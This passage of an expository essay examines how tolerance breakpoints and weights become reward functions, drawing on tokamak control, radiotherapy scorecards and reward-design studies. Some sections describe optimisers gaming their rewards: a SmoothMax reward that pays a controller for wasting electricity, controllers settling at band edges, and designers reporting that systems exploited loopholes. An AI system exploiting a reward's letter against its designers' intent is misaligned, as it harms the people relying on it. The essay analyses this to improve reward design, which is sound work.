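The most protective rule uses only the worst score, so it gives two designs the same rank if their worst scores are equal, even if one is perfect on everything else. Engineers often fix this by adding a very small multiple of the weighted sum. Frommann uses one thousandth, which is enough to break ties and amounts to Vitoriano and Romero's blend with λ close to 0.

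*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* uses a smoother compromise called SmoothMax, which is a weighted average whose weights depend on the scores themselves:

SmoothMax = Σ *wx*e^(α*x*) / Σ *w*e^(α*x*)

Here *x* is the score on one specification, and the sums run over all specifications. When α is 0, the exponentials all equal 1 and the formula is an ordinary weighted average. When α is negative, low scores count for more. At α = −5, a score 0.4 lower than another has about seven times as much influence, before the designer's weights are applied. As α becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest score and the designer's weights matter less.

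The next table applies the rules to four days in the chamber. The weighted average is the chamber's usual reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Day | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Worst score | SmoothMax, α = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 °C off, the rest in band | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1.4 °C off, humidity 11 points off, 16 kWh | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Humidity 13 points off, the rest in band | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
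| 16 kWh, the rest in band | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

All three alternatives put the unacceptable day last and the expensive day above the damp one. But the geometric mean puts the damp day well above the mediocre day, while the worst score and SmoothMax put it below, even though its temperature and energy are both perfect. All three use the same breakpoints and weights from the grower, so only the grower can decide which ranking is right.

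SmoothMax has another fault that a designer could easily overlook. With a negative α, raising a score can lower the result, because it reduces that score's influence on the average. This happens when the score exceeds the current result by more than 1/|α|, or 0.2 when α is −5. Suppose humidity is 13 points off, temperature is in its band and the chamber uses 14 kWh. SmoothMax gives 0.29. If the controller cuts consumption to 10 kWh and nothing else changes, the result falls to 0.25. Until the humidity improves, the controller therefore gets a higher reward by wasting electricity.

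The tokamak researchers describe a milder version of the problem. They write that a strongly negative α gives a strong incentive to improve the worst component but removes the incentive to improve the others, which harms exploration. An α near 0 rewards progress on every component, but each improvement counts for less.

The researchers saw the drawback in a difficult task where the controller has to bring together two X-points, which are saddle points of the magnetic flux. Training from the start with tight reference values for the X-points left an average location error of 1.20 centimetres, compared with 0.67 for the default values. The plasma's shape error rose from 1.1 to 4.5 centimetres and its current error from 0.8 to 6.1 per cent. The researchers think that the low α made this worse. The X-point score was close to zero and dominated the combined score, so improvements elsewhere that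 might have helped the controller find the right configuration had little effect on it. They didn't vary α separately, and the averages come from five training runs with very different outcomes, so it's uncertain how much α contributed. When they trained with the default values first and tightened them later, the location error dropped to 0.29 centimetres.

### Gates

A gate cancels the credit for some specifications when a precondition fails. For example, one rule gives an amplifier no credit for anything else unless its gain is positive.

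Xu and colleagues' circuit reward, which contains that rule, starts with four scores. The scores for gain and bandwidth are the measured value divided by the target, and the score for power is the target divided by the measured value, each capped at 1. Phase margin scores 1 inside its permitted window and 0 outside. Besides the gate on gain, a second gate cancels the credit for gain, bandwidth and phase margin if the circuit's response peaks by more than 6 decibels within the working band. A peak that large means that the circuit distorts the signal.

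A circuit that weakens the signal but meets its other three targets would score 0.75 under a plain average that counted its gain as 0. The gates would reduce that score to 0 and give the same score to every other circuit that fails to amplify, leaving the model with nothing to learn from. Xu and colleagues therefore give circuits with negative gain a small score that depends only on how far their gain is from the target. With a target of 40 decibels, a circuit at −10 gets about 0.003 and one at −20 gets 0.001. Because training divides rewards by their spread within the group, even differences this small push the model toward higher gain when every design in the group fails to amplify.

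Gates prevent only the trade-offs that the designer foresaw. Once a design passes the gates, Xu and colleagues still average its scores, so good results on some targets can make up for failures on others. A design that uses twice the permitted power but meets every other target scores 0.875, which is higher than the 0.85 for a design that reaches 80 per cent of its gain and bandwidth targets and uses 25 per cent too much power. Gates also make the score drop suddenly at a threshold, so a circuit with 6.1 decibels of peaking loses most of the credit that one with 5.9 keeps.

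The same reward also gives a design that meets all four targets within the tolerance a score between 1 and 1.5, depending on how much room it has to spare. Every other design scores less than 1, so a design cannot make up for missing one target by doing better on the other three.

Xu and colleagues also found that a penalty's influence depends on how the training algorithm processes it. The model sometimes proposes edits that the simulator can't use. The reward for those is −0.1, but this penalty had much more influence than its size suggested. When a group contains both unusable edits and working designs, the gap between the two accounts for most of the spread in rewards. Dividing by that spread shrinks the differences among the working designs, so the model learns little about which of them is better. When Xu and colleagues compared validity and performance separately and then added the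 results, the share of attempts that met all four targets within eight turns rose from 79.0 to 85.2 per cent on familiar circuit types, and from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

### Priority orders

Many experts rank requirements by priority rather than decide how much of one to trade for another. A passenger, for example, doesn't want a smoother ride in return for a slightly higher chance of a crash. In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) built rewards for robots around three classes of requirement: safety first, then the target the robot has to reach, then comfort. Their example is a small racing car that must not hit the walls, must complete a lap in a limited time, and should stay near the centre of the track, keep its speed within limits and steer gently.

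These requirements conflict. A car that never drops below its minimum speed and never steers sharply can't get round a tight bend. A weighted sum would need a weight on comfort small enough that the car could still get round the bends on every track. Berducci and colleagues instead multiply the reward for the target by the one for safety, and the reward for comfort by both, so the car earns little for comfort when it is unsafe or making no progress. In experiments on eight simulated robot tasks, the trained policies followed the comfort requirements that were compatible with safety and the target, and ignored those that weren't.

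A strict order implies an infinite exchange rate, which people rarely want for even the smallest improvements. If temperature had absolute priority in the chamber, the controller would use any amount of electricity to reduce the error by a hundredth of a degree. The inner breakpoint prevents this because the temperature requirement is satisfied once the error is below 0.5 °C, and the controller can then work on lowering the electricity bill. But if the band is too tight for the equipment to reach, the controller never starts on the bill, and the grower's interest in lowering it has no effect.

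Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, work out how far apart the numbers must be for a priority order to hold over time. They sort the situations a system can be in into tiers from worst to best, and every situation in a tier gets the same reward. The system discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so a constant reward *r* received for ever is worth *r* / (1 − γ). Their condition is that all rewards are zero or negative and that, for each pair of neighbouring tiers,

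reward in the lower tier < reward in the higher tier / (1 − γ)

The penalties are set so that a single step in a lower tier reduces the total discounted reward by more than staying in the tier above for ever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each penalty therefore has to be more than ten times the one above it, so four tiers might get 0, −0.1, −1.1 and −11.1.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this rules out one kind of bad policy. Suppose a task ends when the agent reaches a goal or hits an obstacle, and the aims are to reach the goal early and avoid obstacles for as long as possible. No other policy can do better than the best policy under the reward on one aim without doing worse on the other. Rewards that only have the right order often fail this test. The researchers generated 1,000 random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, always ranking lava below ordinary squares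 and ordinary squares below the goal. For 90.5 per cent of these rewards, the best policy under the reward was worse than some other policy by this standard.

The guarantee does not settle harder choices. Zhou and colleagues ask whether a 5 per cent better chance of reaching the goal justifies an 8 per cent higher chance of hitting an obstacle, and under their standard the two policies are incomparable. The reward still ranks one above the other, depending on the numbers the designer chose. The proof also requires a goal that ends the task. The growth chamber has no such goal, because its controller has to hold good conditions for 20 days.

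Steep ratios also cause numerical problems. Zhou and colleagues scaled the rewards to between −1 and 0 to train neural networks. With many tiers, the rewards for the better tiers fell between −10⁻⁶ and −10⁻¹⁵, and the network could hardly distinguish them. In one navigation task, learning got steadily worse beyond five tiers, although more tiers had helped in simpler settings.

### Computing the slopes from ranges

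Physical programming replaces weights with a finer description of each specification. The designer divides its values into six ranges: ideal, desirable, tolerable, undesirable, highly undesirable and unacceptable. The method then computes the penalty curves. Utyuzhnikov, Fantini and Guenov, in *A Method for Generating a Well-Distributed Pareto Set in Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization*, set out the rules for a version with smooth curves. With straight lines between the boundaries, as in linear physical programming, the calculation goes like this:

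1. Give every specification the same penalty at the same boundary. The end of "tolerable" costs the same for temperature as for energy.
2. Make each range add β*n* times as much penalty as the range before it, where *n* is the number of specifications and β is a number greater than 1.
3. Divide the penalty that a range adds by the width of the range. This gives the slope.
4. Check that the slopes get steeper from one range to the next. If they don't, raise β.
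5. Minimise the sum of the penalties, and exclude every design with an unacceptable value.

The factor *n* in the second step makes one bad result outweigh several mediocre ones. With three specifications and β = 1.1, each range adds 3.3 times as much as the one before it. If crossing the desirable range adds 1, crossing the tolerable range adds 3.3 and crossing the undesirable range adds 10.9. Taking all three specifications across the tolerable range adds 9.9, which is less than the 10.9 added by taking a single one across the undesirable range.

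ElSayed, Kongar and Gupta (2016), in *Fuzzy Linear Physical Programming for Multiple Criteria Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, repeat an example from Achille Messac, who developed physical programming, and his coauthors. A factory can comfortably make 25 units of product A and 10 of product B a month, and higher output strains it. Each unit of A earns 12,000 dollars and each unit of B earns 10,000, and investors demand a monthly profit of 580,000. The comfortable plan earns only 400,000, so the factory has to go beyond it somewhere. With two criteria and β = 1.1, each range adds 2.2 times as much penalty as the last:

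| Range | Penalty added | Product A | Slope for A | Product B | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 1.00 | 25–31 | 0.17 | 10–18 | 0.13 |
| Tolerable | 2.20 | 31–36 | 0.44 | 18–26 | 0.28 |
| Undesirable | 4.84 | 36–44 | 0.61 | 26–33 | 0.69 |
| Highly undesirable | 10.65 | 44–50 | 1.77 | 33–40 | 1.52 |

The optimiser raises output wherever an extra dollar of profit adds the least penalty. It raises B to 18 units, then A to 31, then B again to 20.8 to get the rest of the profit. The final plan is desirable for A and tolerable for B, with a total penalty of 2.77. Any β above 1 leads to the same plan. When Messac and his coauthors used goal programming, in which the designer chooses the weights directly, they got two different answers: 25 units of A with 28 of B, or 40 of A with 10 of B. Each keeps one product at its ideal level and pushes the other into the undesirable range.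 On the computed curves, those plans have penalties of 4.6 and 5.6.

The method uses weights even though the designer never states them. In the desirable range, one unit of A trades for 1.33 units of B only because that range is 6 units wide for A and 8 for B. Utyuzhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the designer's preferences play somewhat the same role as weights in other methods. The first step also treats 1.5 °C and 18 kWh as equally bad if a grower labels both "undesirable", though the grower may only mean that each is bad of its kind.

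The slopes also depend on the number of specifications. If the grower adds a fourth, such as light, the factor rises from 3.3 to 4.4, and undesirable temperatures are penalized more heavily relative to tolerable ones, even though the grower's view of temperature hasn't changed. With ten specifications and the same β, the highly undesirable range adds 1,331 times as much penalty as the desirable one. The exact position of a boundary then matters far more than where a value falls between boundaries, and the grower may have placed that boundary by a rough guess.

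## Where do the breakpoints come from, and can they be trusted?

Some breakpoints come from experts, while others come from engineers who needed the system to learn, or from undocumented tuning. The formula contains only the number, so a grower's rough guess has the same effect on the controller as a boundary backed by years of trials.

### Scorecards

Radiotherapy has unusually well-documented breakpoints, because clinics use scorecards to compare treatment plans. A scorecard lists measurements of the dose and assigns points to a few values of each. Straight lines usually connect these values, and the points for all the measurements add up to a total. *Initial evaluation of automated treatment planning software* (Gintz, Latifi and colleagues, 2016) describes the general shape, which is the growth chamber's penalty curve turned into a score.

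Their entry for the parotid glands, which produce saliva, is based on solid evidence. A mean dose of 15 gray earns 15 points, 26 gray earns 10, 39 gray earns 5, and anything higher earns none. The doses come from a published curve that relates dose to the risk of losing more than three quarters of saliva flow after a year. That risk is about 5 per cent at 15 gray, 25 per cent at 26 gray and up to 50 per cent at 39 gray, so each five-point step between these doses corresponds to 20 to 25 percentage points of risk.

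The maximum of 15 points has weaker support. Covering the tumour is worth 25, because curing the cancer matters more than preserving saliva and because other glands also make saliva. These reasons explain why covering the tumour is worth more, but not why the values are 25 and 15. Gintz and colleagues accept that any ranking of clinical priorities is partly subjective.

Some bands also reflect the habits of one clinic. A plan in this clinic earns 20 points if its highest dose is at most 73.5 gray, and none if it is 74.9 gray or more. The band is 1.4 gray wide, so each gray within it is worth about 14 points, almost as much as the full score for sparing a parotid gland. A national trial protocol for similar patients was far more lenient. It allowed hot spots of up to 77 gray inside the target, or up to 82 gray as a minor deviation, and did not count hot spots smaller than a cubic centimetre.

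In one comparison, the choice between these limits determined which plans came out better. Gintz and colleagues compared ten plans by a human planner with ten by commercial software for the same patients. On the clinic's scorecard, the human plans averaged 65 per cent of the possible points and the software's plans averaged 60. The software gave lower doses to several organs, but its highest doses averaged 75.5 gray, compared with 73.7 for the human plans. Nine of the software's ten plans complied with the trial protocol, and Gintz and colleagues consider its organ doses preferable for anyone satisfied with the protocol's limits on hot and cold spots.

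Other teams have a group settle the numbers. In *Plan quality assessment of modern radiotherapy delivery techniques in left-sided breast cancer*, radiation oncologists used the nominal group technique, a structured discussion in which members typically write their proposals alone before the group compares them. They narrowed 53 candidate measurements to 12, each with a value for zero points and a value for full points. A prostate scorecard in *Sharing a flexible urethral sparing SBRT prostate RapidPlan model* has 35 measurements and 229 points. Several physicians contributed to it, including some who authored the trial it follows. A group's agreement on a number doesn't show that its members would have chosen it independently.

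The value that earns full points is often an aspiration rather than a tolerance. Rayn, Magliari and colleagues (2024), in *Dosimetric scorecards express precise clinical intent*, explain that zero points mark a violation of the protocol, the steep part of the curve covers acceptable variation, and the top part is aspirational. They often put the maximum out of reach on purpose, so that further improvement still earns points and the score separates good plans from very good ones. *Automated hippocampal sparing whole brain radiotherapy with simultaneous integrated boost* describes several rounds of revision for the same reason. A reader who takes the full-score value to mean "good enough" will therefore misunderstand what the clinicians want.

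Even a careful scorecard reflects only one set of priorities. Rayn and colleagues, some of whom work for the radiotherapy company Varian, built two models for planning whole-brain radiotherapy that spares the hippocampi, which are important for memory. One was built to prioritise sparing. The other allows a higher dose to the hippocampi, 11.0 gray on average instead of 7.6, so that 98.9 per cent of the target receives the full dose instead of 95.1. Both meet the limits of the relevant trials. The first model's plans score higher on the scorecard for maximum sparing (93 per cent against 81), while the second's score higher on the scorecard for better coverage (86 per cent against 79).

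### From scorecard to reward

Gao, Park and Jia (2024), in *Human-like intelligent automatic treatment planning of head and neck cancer radiation therapy*, used a scorecard directly as a reward. Their scorecard, from the commercial scoring system ProKnow, was the version used in a 2023 planning competition. It awards points for a series of dose measurements, for a total between 0 and 150. Their system adjusts eight priorities in a clinical planning program. After each adjustment, the program computes a new plan, and the reward is the new total minus the old one. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the system learns to finish with as many points as possible.

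The system scored 139.08 in the competition, which placed it 21st against 149 human plans. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 20 patients their hospital had already treated. Its plans averaged 125.33 points and the clinical plans 117.76, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. For one patient, the system's plan scored 130.86 and the clinical plan 108.29, but the system's plan had larger hot spots in two target regions. The scorecard had no entry for these hot spots, and Gao and colleagues write that they might not be clinically acceptable. The human planners had followed the hospital's guidelines, under which every target should get an even dose.

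These breakpoints came from a competition, became part of a reward, and were then applied to patients at a hospital with different goals. In *A retrospective study on the investigation of potential dosimetric benefits*, another team adapted ProKnow before using it, dropping the criteria that their clinic's guidelines didn't include and modifying some scoring functions to fit the clinic's goals. Even an adapted scorecard applies the same limits to every patient, but *Bridging Access Gaps in Radiotherapy* notes that a patient's own clinical goals sometimes call for departures from the standard limits.

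### How well experts agree

In *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment Among Radiation Oncologists*, Cagni, Botti and colleagues (2021) measured how much ratings of treatment plans depend on who gives them. Five radiation oncologists and four medical physicists from one Italian hospital department scored 65 plans for 15 patients on a scale from 1 to 7. Scores of 1 and 2 meant unacceptable, 3 to 5 meant acceptable if further planning couldn't improve the plan, and 6 and 7 meant acceptable as it stood. The boundary between 2 and 3 therefore works like an outer breakpoint, and the one between 5 and 6 like an inner breakpoint.

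Among the 36 possible pairs of the nine observers, the median pair gave the same score to 27.7 per cent of the plans and agreed on whether a plan was acceptable for 78.5 per cent. Oncologists agreed with each other no better than with physicists. Much of the agreement on acceptability could arise by chance, because most observers accepted most plans. The median observer rejected 18.8 per cent, and two people who each rejected that share at random would agree on about 69 per cent. The strictest observer rejected 23 of the 65 plans, and the most lenient rejected only 4.

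If plans differed only in overall quality and each observer rejected every plan below a personal breakpoint, two observers would disagree on exactly the plans between their breakpoints. At 78.5 per cent agreement, that would be 14 of the 65 plans.

The same level of disagreement would matter a great deal in the growth chamber. Suppose two equally qualified growers review records of past days, with temperature errors spread evenly between 0 and 3 °C. If they disagree on 21.5 per cent of the days, their outer breakpoints are about 0.65 °C apart. One might say 2 °C and the other 1.35 °C. Using the second breakpoint instead of the first raises the penalty for a degree of error from 3.3 points to 5 / 0.85 = 5.9. The controller will then use up to 19.6 kWh to remove that degree instead of 11.1, about three quarters more.

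The same person doesn't always give the same answer twice either. One physicist and one oncologist scored all the plans again at least a month later. The physicist gave the same verdict, acceptable or unacceptable, on 96.9 per cent of the plans, and the oncologist on 86.2 per cent. In the chamber, that would correspond to moving the breakpoint by about 0.1 °C for the physicist and 0.4 °C for the oncologist. The difference may be between the two individuals rather than their professions, since only one person from each scored the plans again.

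This calculation attributes all of the disagreement to the breakpoint, which probably overstates the breakpoint's role. Cagni and colleagues suspect that observers often disagreed about weights, judging the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses differently. They also asked each observer which improvement a plan needed most. In the second round, the physicist named the same improvement as in the first for 46 per cent of the plans, and the oncologist for only 28 per cent. Both repeated their verdicts much more consistently than their reasons, so a designer should expect weights to be harder to elicit than limits.

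The observers also judged whole plans. Specialists who share a protocol might agree better on a limit for a single measurement, such as the highest dose to the spinal cord, but that wouldn't settle which plans are acceptable. All the clinical plans met the department's hard limits, but the median observer rejected 14.8 per cent of them. The observers didn't have the patients' clinical information, which may have made some plans look worse than they were. They also saw all the plans for a patient side by side, and Cagni and colleagues think a plan may seem unacceptable merely because a much better one is next to it.

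### Errors the expert has never seen

If a verdict depends on the alternatives in view, a tolerance probably depends on the results an expert has seen. A grower who considers an average error of 0.5 °C harmless may have learned this from thermostats that swing above and below the target. A trained controller could produce the same average error by keeping the chamber 0.5 °C too cold for all 20 days, because that saves electricity. The breakpoint would still treat this error as harmless, even though the grower has never seen what constant cold of this kind does to seedlings.

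People who do a job by hand also meet requirements that nobody has listed. Planners who keep the dose uniform, whether from habit or to follow their hospital's guidelines, will rarely produce a plan that scores well but has bad hot spots. A scorecard with no entry for hot spots can therefore rank their plans sensibly. But it may rank an optimiser's plans badly, even if every breakpoint on it was right for plans made by hand.

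However, some of Cagni and colleagues' results suggest that specialists don't necessarily find an optimiser's work strange or hard to judge. The observers agreed more often on the best plans from optimisation software than on the clinical plans. The median pair reached the same verdict on 93.3 per cent of these optimised plans, compared with 80.0 per cent of the clinical ones, and the median observer rejected only 4.4 per cent of the optimised plans. But the software used a list of limits, goals and priorities that all nine observers had helped to write. Also, two observers who each rejected 4.4 per cent of the plans at random would still agree on about 92 per cent. The result shows that the plans were good, but it provides little evidence of where experts would draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable optimised plans.

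### Breakpoints that help the system learn

An engineer can also choose a breakpoint because training works better with it. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports an experiment on this. The researchers started with an easy task, in which the controller only has to keep a simulated plasma in its existing shape. When they tightened the default reference values from 0.5 and 5 centimetres to 0 and 2.5, the average shape error fell from 0.567 to 0.201 centimetres.

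The formulas suggest why. On the default curve, reducing the error below 0.5 centimetres adds nothing to the score, and the trained controllers ended up just above that. On the tightened curve, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.2 centimetres adds 0.17 to the score.

The same change failed on the hard task of bringing two X-points together when controllers trained with the tight curve from the start. It worked when they trained with the default curve first, and switching to the tight curve then cut the X-point error from 0.669 to 0.289 centimetres. Continuing with the default curve reduced the error only to 0.541 centimetres, so most of the improvement came from the tight curve rather than the extra training.

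The formulas also show that the tight curve gives little signal far from the target. If the controller reduces an X-point's error from 8 centimetres to 6, the score for that X-point rises by 0.039 on the default curve and by 0.0015 on the tight curve, about 25 times less. An increase that small is easy to miss among the random variation of training. The controller never has to cross this nearly flat region in the easy task, because the plasma starts close to its target, but in the hard task it may have to cross it by luck.

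The curve that helps a controller learn to find the target is therefore different from the one that helps it learn to be precise. Changing the curve gradually doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On the easy task, the researchers tried reducing the outer value from 10 to 2.5 centimetres over the first 60 per cent of training. The final error was 0.490 centimetres, hardly better than with the default curve. The learning algorithm estimates how much reward each situation will lead to, and the researchers suspect that this estimate lagged behind the changing scores. They didn't try the gradual schedule on the hard task, where an easy start would have been more useful.

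Precision in simulation also didn't carry over reliably to the real machine. On the easy task, the controller trained with the tight curve had an error of 0.178 centimetres in simulation, against 0.350 for the one trained with the default curve. On the real tokamak, the tight-curve controller did worse, with an error of 0.863 centimetres against 0.698. Each figure comes from a single experiment, so the order may be due to chance. The researchers guess that the more precise controller coped less well with a plasma whose electrical resistance was near the edge of the range it had trained on. If so, a controller trained with a tolerance much finer than the simulator's own accuracy may learn the simulator's peculiarities.

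On the hard task, the controller with the tightened second stage had a lower average X-point error on the real machine than an older controller (1.74 centimetres instead of 3.66), but it lost control of the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over.

In later work on a different tokamak, Subbotin and colleagues went back to a wide curve, with an outer value of 8 centimetres. One of their best controllers kept the average shape error below 1.2 centimetres in most of the experiments they analysed, so the outer value is more than six times its usual error. Physicists would hardly call an error of 7 centimetres tolerable on that evidence. The outer value gives the controller a usable signal when its errors are still large, and the inner value of 0 means that the reward still increases as small errors shrink.

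### Trial and error

Designers rarely get such settings right the first time. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners about the last reward they had designed. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, and 15 had drawn on a reward someone else had written. Thirteen had changed the reward because learning had stalled at an unsatisfactory level, and seven because the system had exploited a loophole.

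A reward adjusted until training succeeds may suit only that training method. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its real goal is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents met the real goal.

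They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. The correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect on a smaller set of 107 rewards. One of these rewards led to a score of 232,055 on the real goal with one algorithm and 107 with another.

The same could happen to a tolerance band. If a designer widens the grower's outer breakpoint from 2 to 3 °C because the controller wasn't learning, the new number suits that algorithm with those settings. If a colleague later replaces the algorithm, the reason for 3 °C is gone, but the number stays in the code and looks like the grower's own figure.

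Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning spend an hour designing a reward for the grid and choosing an algorithm and its settings. All but one shaped the reward to help the agent, even though every available algorithm could learn from the real goal alone. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm for one that scored 1,031. The criterion is broad, since one algorithm out of three was enough, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

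Fifty-three per cent of the final rewards didn't describe the task correctly in every layout, mainly because of how people chose the numbers. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions by how good each is at a given moment, and only 30 per cent mentioned that the rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat, because an agent that keeps drinking collects 0.3 points at almost every step, while one that looks for food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

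Asking experts about tolerances can lead to the same mistake, because their answers describe how bad one error is, not how errors add up. In the chamber, one day with an error of 2 °C loses 5 points, the same total as five days with an error of 0.8 °C each. A grower who has lost a whole tray to one cold day may find this absurd, but questions about the acceptable error on a single day would not reveal that objection.

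The evidence comes from one toy problem, and most of the participants were students who had an hour to work on it. An engineering team with months to work on a reward may notice more of its faults. The team will also tune the reward many more times, and each round can move the numbers further from what the expert said.

### What is left of the expert's number

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward, one to state the problem and one to adjust to help the algorithm learn. For the chamber, the designer would keep the grower's 0.5 and 2 °C in the first version but could change them in the second.

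*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) builds this separation into training. Designers usually add a helper reward to the task reward and have to find a weight that keeps the helper from overriding the task. Other methods add the helper in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but Lee and colleagues found that these often do worse than training on the helper reward alone. Their method trains two policies side by side, one on the helper reward and one on both rewards. Whenever the second does worse on the task than the first, the method gives the task reward more weight. They also asked non-experts to write helper rewards for simulated robots. Ordinary training on these rewards often failed, while the new method could match the performance achieved with expert-written rewards. The method still relies on a correct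 task reward, so it would not correct a grower's mistaken tolerance.

Without a separate record of the original numbers, we may be able to recover little of the expert's judgement. The table shows the reward that each of the three tokamak curves gives for a shape error of exactly 2 centimetres, the limit that Degrave and colleagues aimed for.

| Curve | Full score up to | Score of 0.1 at | Score for a 2 cm error |
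|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 cm | 5 cm | 0.55 |
| Tightened for precision | 0 cm | 2.5 cm | 0.17 |
| Subbotin and colleagues | 0 cm | 8 cm | 0.65 |

Nobody could work out the original aim from these curves. Subbotin and colleagues used a different machine and may have had a different aim, but the first two curves come from work on the same tokamak. The parotid scorecard is easier to trust, because a clinician can trace its 26 gray figure to a 25 per cent risk of losing most of the saliva flow and decide whether that risk still seems acceptable.

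## What does an optimiser do with the letter of the bands?

Even if the grower states every number as intended and the formula uses those numbers unchanged, a well-trained controller may run the chamber in ways the grower would object to. Simple arithmetic on the formula can predict several of these behaviours before training starts.

### Settling at the edge

When the room is colder than the chamber, keeping the seedlings slightly cold saves electricity. The first 0.5 °C of error carries no penalty, while each kWh saved adds 0.3 points when daily use is between 10 and 20 kWh. If the chamber could hold a steady temperature, the controller would therefore settle exactly 0.5 °C below target, whether each degree of warmth takes 1 kWh a day or 11.

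Real temperatures vary, so suppose that the offset from the target is constant within a day but varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C around the average the controller aims for. A controller that aims for an offset of 0.5 °C is then outside the band on half the days, and its expected penalty is about 0.27 points a day. One that aims for 0.1 °C is two standard deviations inside the band, and its expected penalty is about 0.006 points a day. Aiming for 0.1 °C therefore gains 0.26 points, equivalent to 0.87 kWh. If the extra 0.4 °C of warmth uses more electricity than that, aiming for the edge of the band scores higher.

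The controller can also aim for something in between. Aiming slightly colder adds 3.33 points per degree to the penalty, but only on days already outside the band. The best aim is therefore where 3.33 times the share of days outside the band equals the points saved per degree. If a degree of warmth takes 2 kWh a day (0.6 points), the best aim is 0.32 °C below target, with 18 per cent of days outside the band. At 5.6 kWh per degree the best aim is 0.5 °C below target, and at 10 kWh it is 0.76 °C below, which puts nine days in ten outside the band. The safety margin depends on the points lost per degree of warmth and the size of the fluctuations, not on how seedlings grow between 0 and 0.5 °C below target.

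Something similar may have happened in the radiotherapy plans of Moradi and colleagues, where the dose to the rectum moved towards its limit in every test patient. In one patient it rose from 73 to 96 per cent of the limit, while the share of the tumour receiving at least double the prescribed dose fell from 30 to 19 per cent. The plan's score rose from 87 to 95. The reward included a bonus for low organ doses, but shrinking these hot spots evidently added more to it.

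The reward may not be the whole explanation. In another patient, the dose to the small bowel rose from 84.5 to 99.96 per cent of its limit, although the plan's score fell slightly. A separate optimiser computes each plan by minimising its own formula, which adds a penalty starting exactly at each organ's limit, so it could also have produced doses just below the limit.

### Taguchi's objection

The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi, whose methods became well known in Western industry in the 1980s, rejected the idea that everything inside a tolerance is equally good. He held that any departure from the target causes a loss to somebody, and he measured it with a quadratic loss function:

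loss = *k* × (value − target)²

Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues illustrate this in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering* with a resistor specified at 5 ± 0.1 ohms. If a resistor at the limit causes a loss of 30 cents, *k* is 30 dollars per square ohm. Resistors of 5.099 and 5.101 ohms then cause similar losses, 29.4 and 30.6 cents, which makes sense because nobody could tell them apart in use. A pass-or-fail rule would put the losses at 0 and 30 cents.

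The chamber's curve has no such jump at the limit, but it treats every point inside the band as equally good, which Taguchi's loss does not. Averaged over many items, Taguchi's loss is *k* times the sum of the variance and the squared distance between the average and the target. That sum is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 for the controller that aims for 0.5 °C, and 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 for the one that aims for 0.1 °C. By this measure, sitting at the edge is almost six times as bad as aiming for 0.1 °C, whatever the value of *k*.

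His followers often cite a comparison of two Sony television factories. As Riemer (2002) summarises it, Sony's engineers had set limits for colour density. In one factory's televisions, colour density was spread evenly between the limits, while in the other's it followed a bell curve centred near the target. Customers were more satisfied with the second factory's televisions, and its warranty costs were lower.

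Taguchi's formula would predict this. If the limits lie three standard deviations from the target at the second factory, the evenly spread sets have three times its average loss, even though about three in a thousand of the second factory's sets fall outside the limits. A third factory that made every set exactly at the limit would have nine times the loss. An optimiser that settles at the edge resembles this third factory, so it could do worse than the factory with evenly spread sets, which Taguchi's followers use as a warning.

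The comparison is weak evidence, though. *Taguchi Analysis* calls it famous and identifies the factories as Sony's in the United States and Japan. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, traces the comparison to an article by Taguchi and Don Clausing. Neither Riemer nor Accendo Reliability gives figures for satisfaction or warranty costs. The two factories probably also had different suppliers, staff and customers, so colour density may not have caused the difference.

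The mathematical argument for a parabola is also limited. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Robust System Design* requires a smooth loss that is zero at the target, and approximates it with a Taylor series, which is a sum of powers of the deviation. Close to a minimum, the first power drops out and the square usually dominates. But this doesn't determine how steep the parabola is, and it may be so shallow that the loss near the target is negligible. Trip (1991) says in *Taguchi Methods for Quality Engineering* that the parabola is a convenience, because working out the true loss is practically impossible and a waste of energy.

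Taguchi's loss formula can give odd answers far from the tolerance limit. For qualities where more is better, the loss is a constant *k* divided by the square of the value. Maghsoodloo and colleagues apply this to cables with a minimum breaking strength, where failure costs 5,000 dollars. A cable exactly at the minimum has a loss of 5,000 dollars, so one twice as strong has a loss of 1,250 dollars. But a buyer whose cables all have twice the required strength is unlikely to lose anything close to 1,250 dollars on each.

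### When the flat stretch is real

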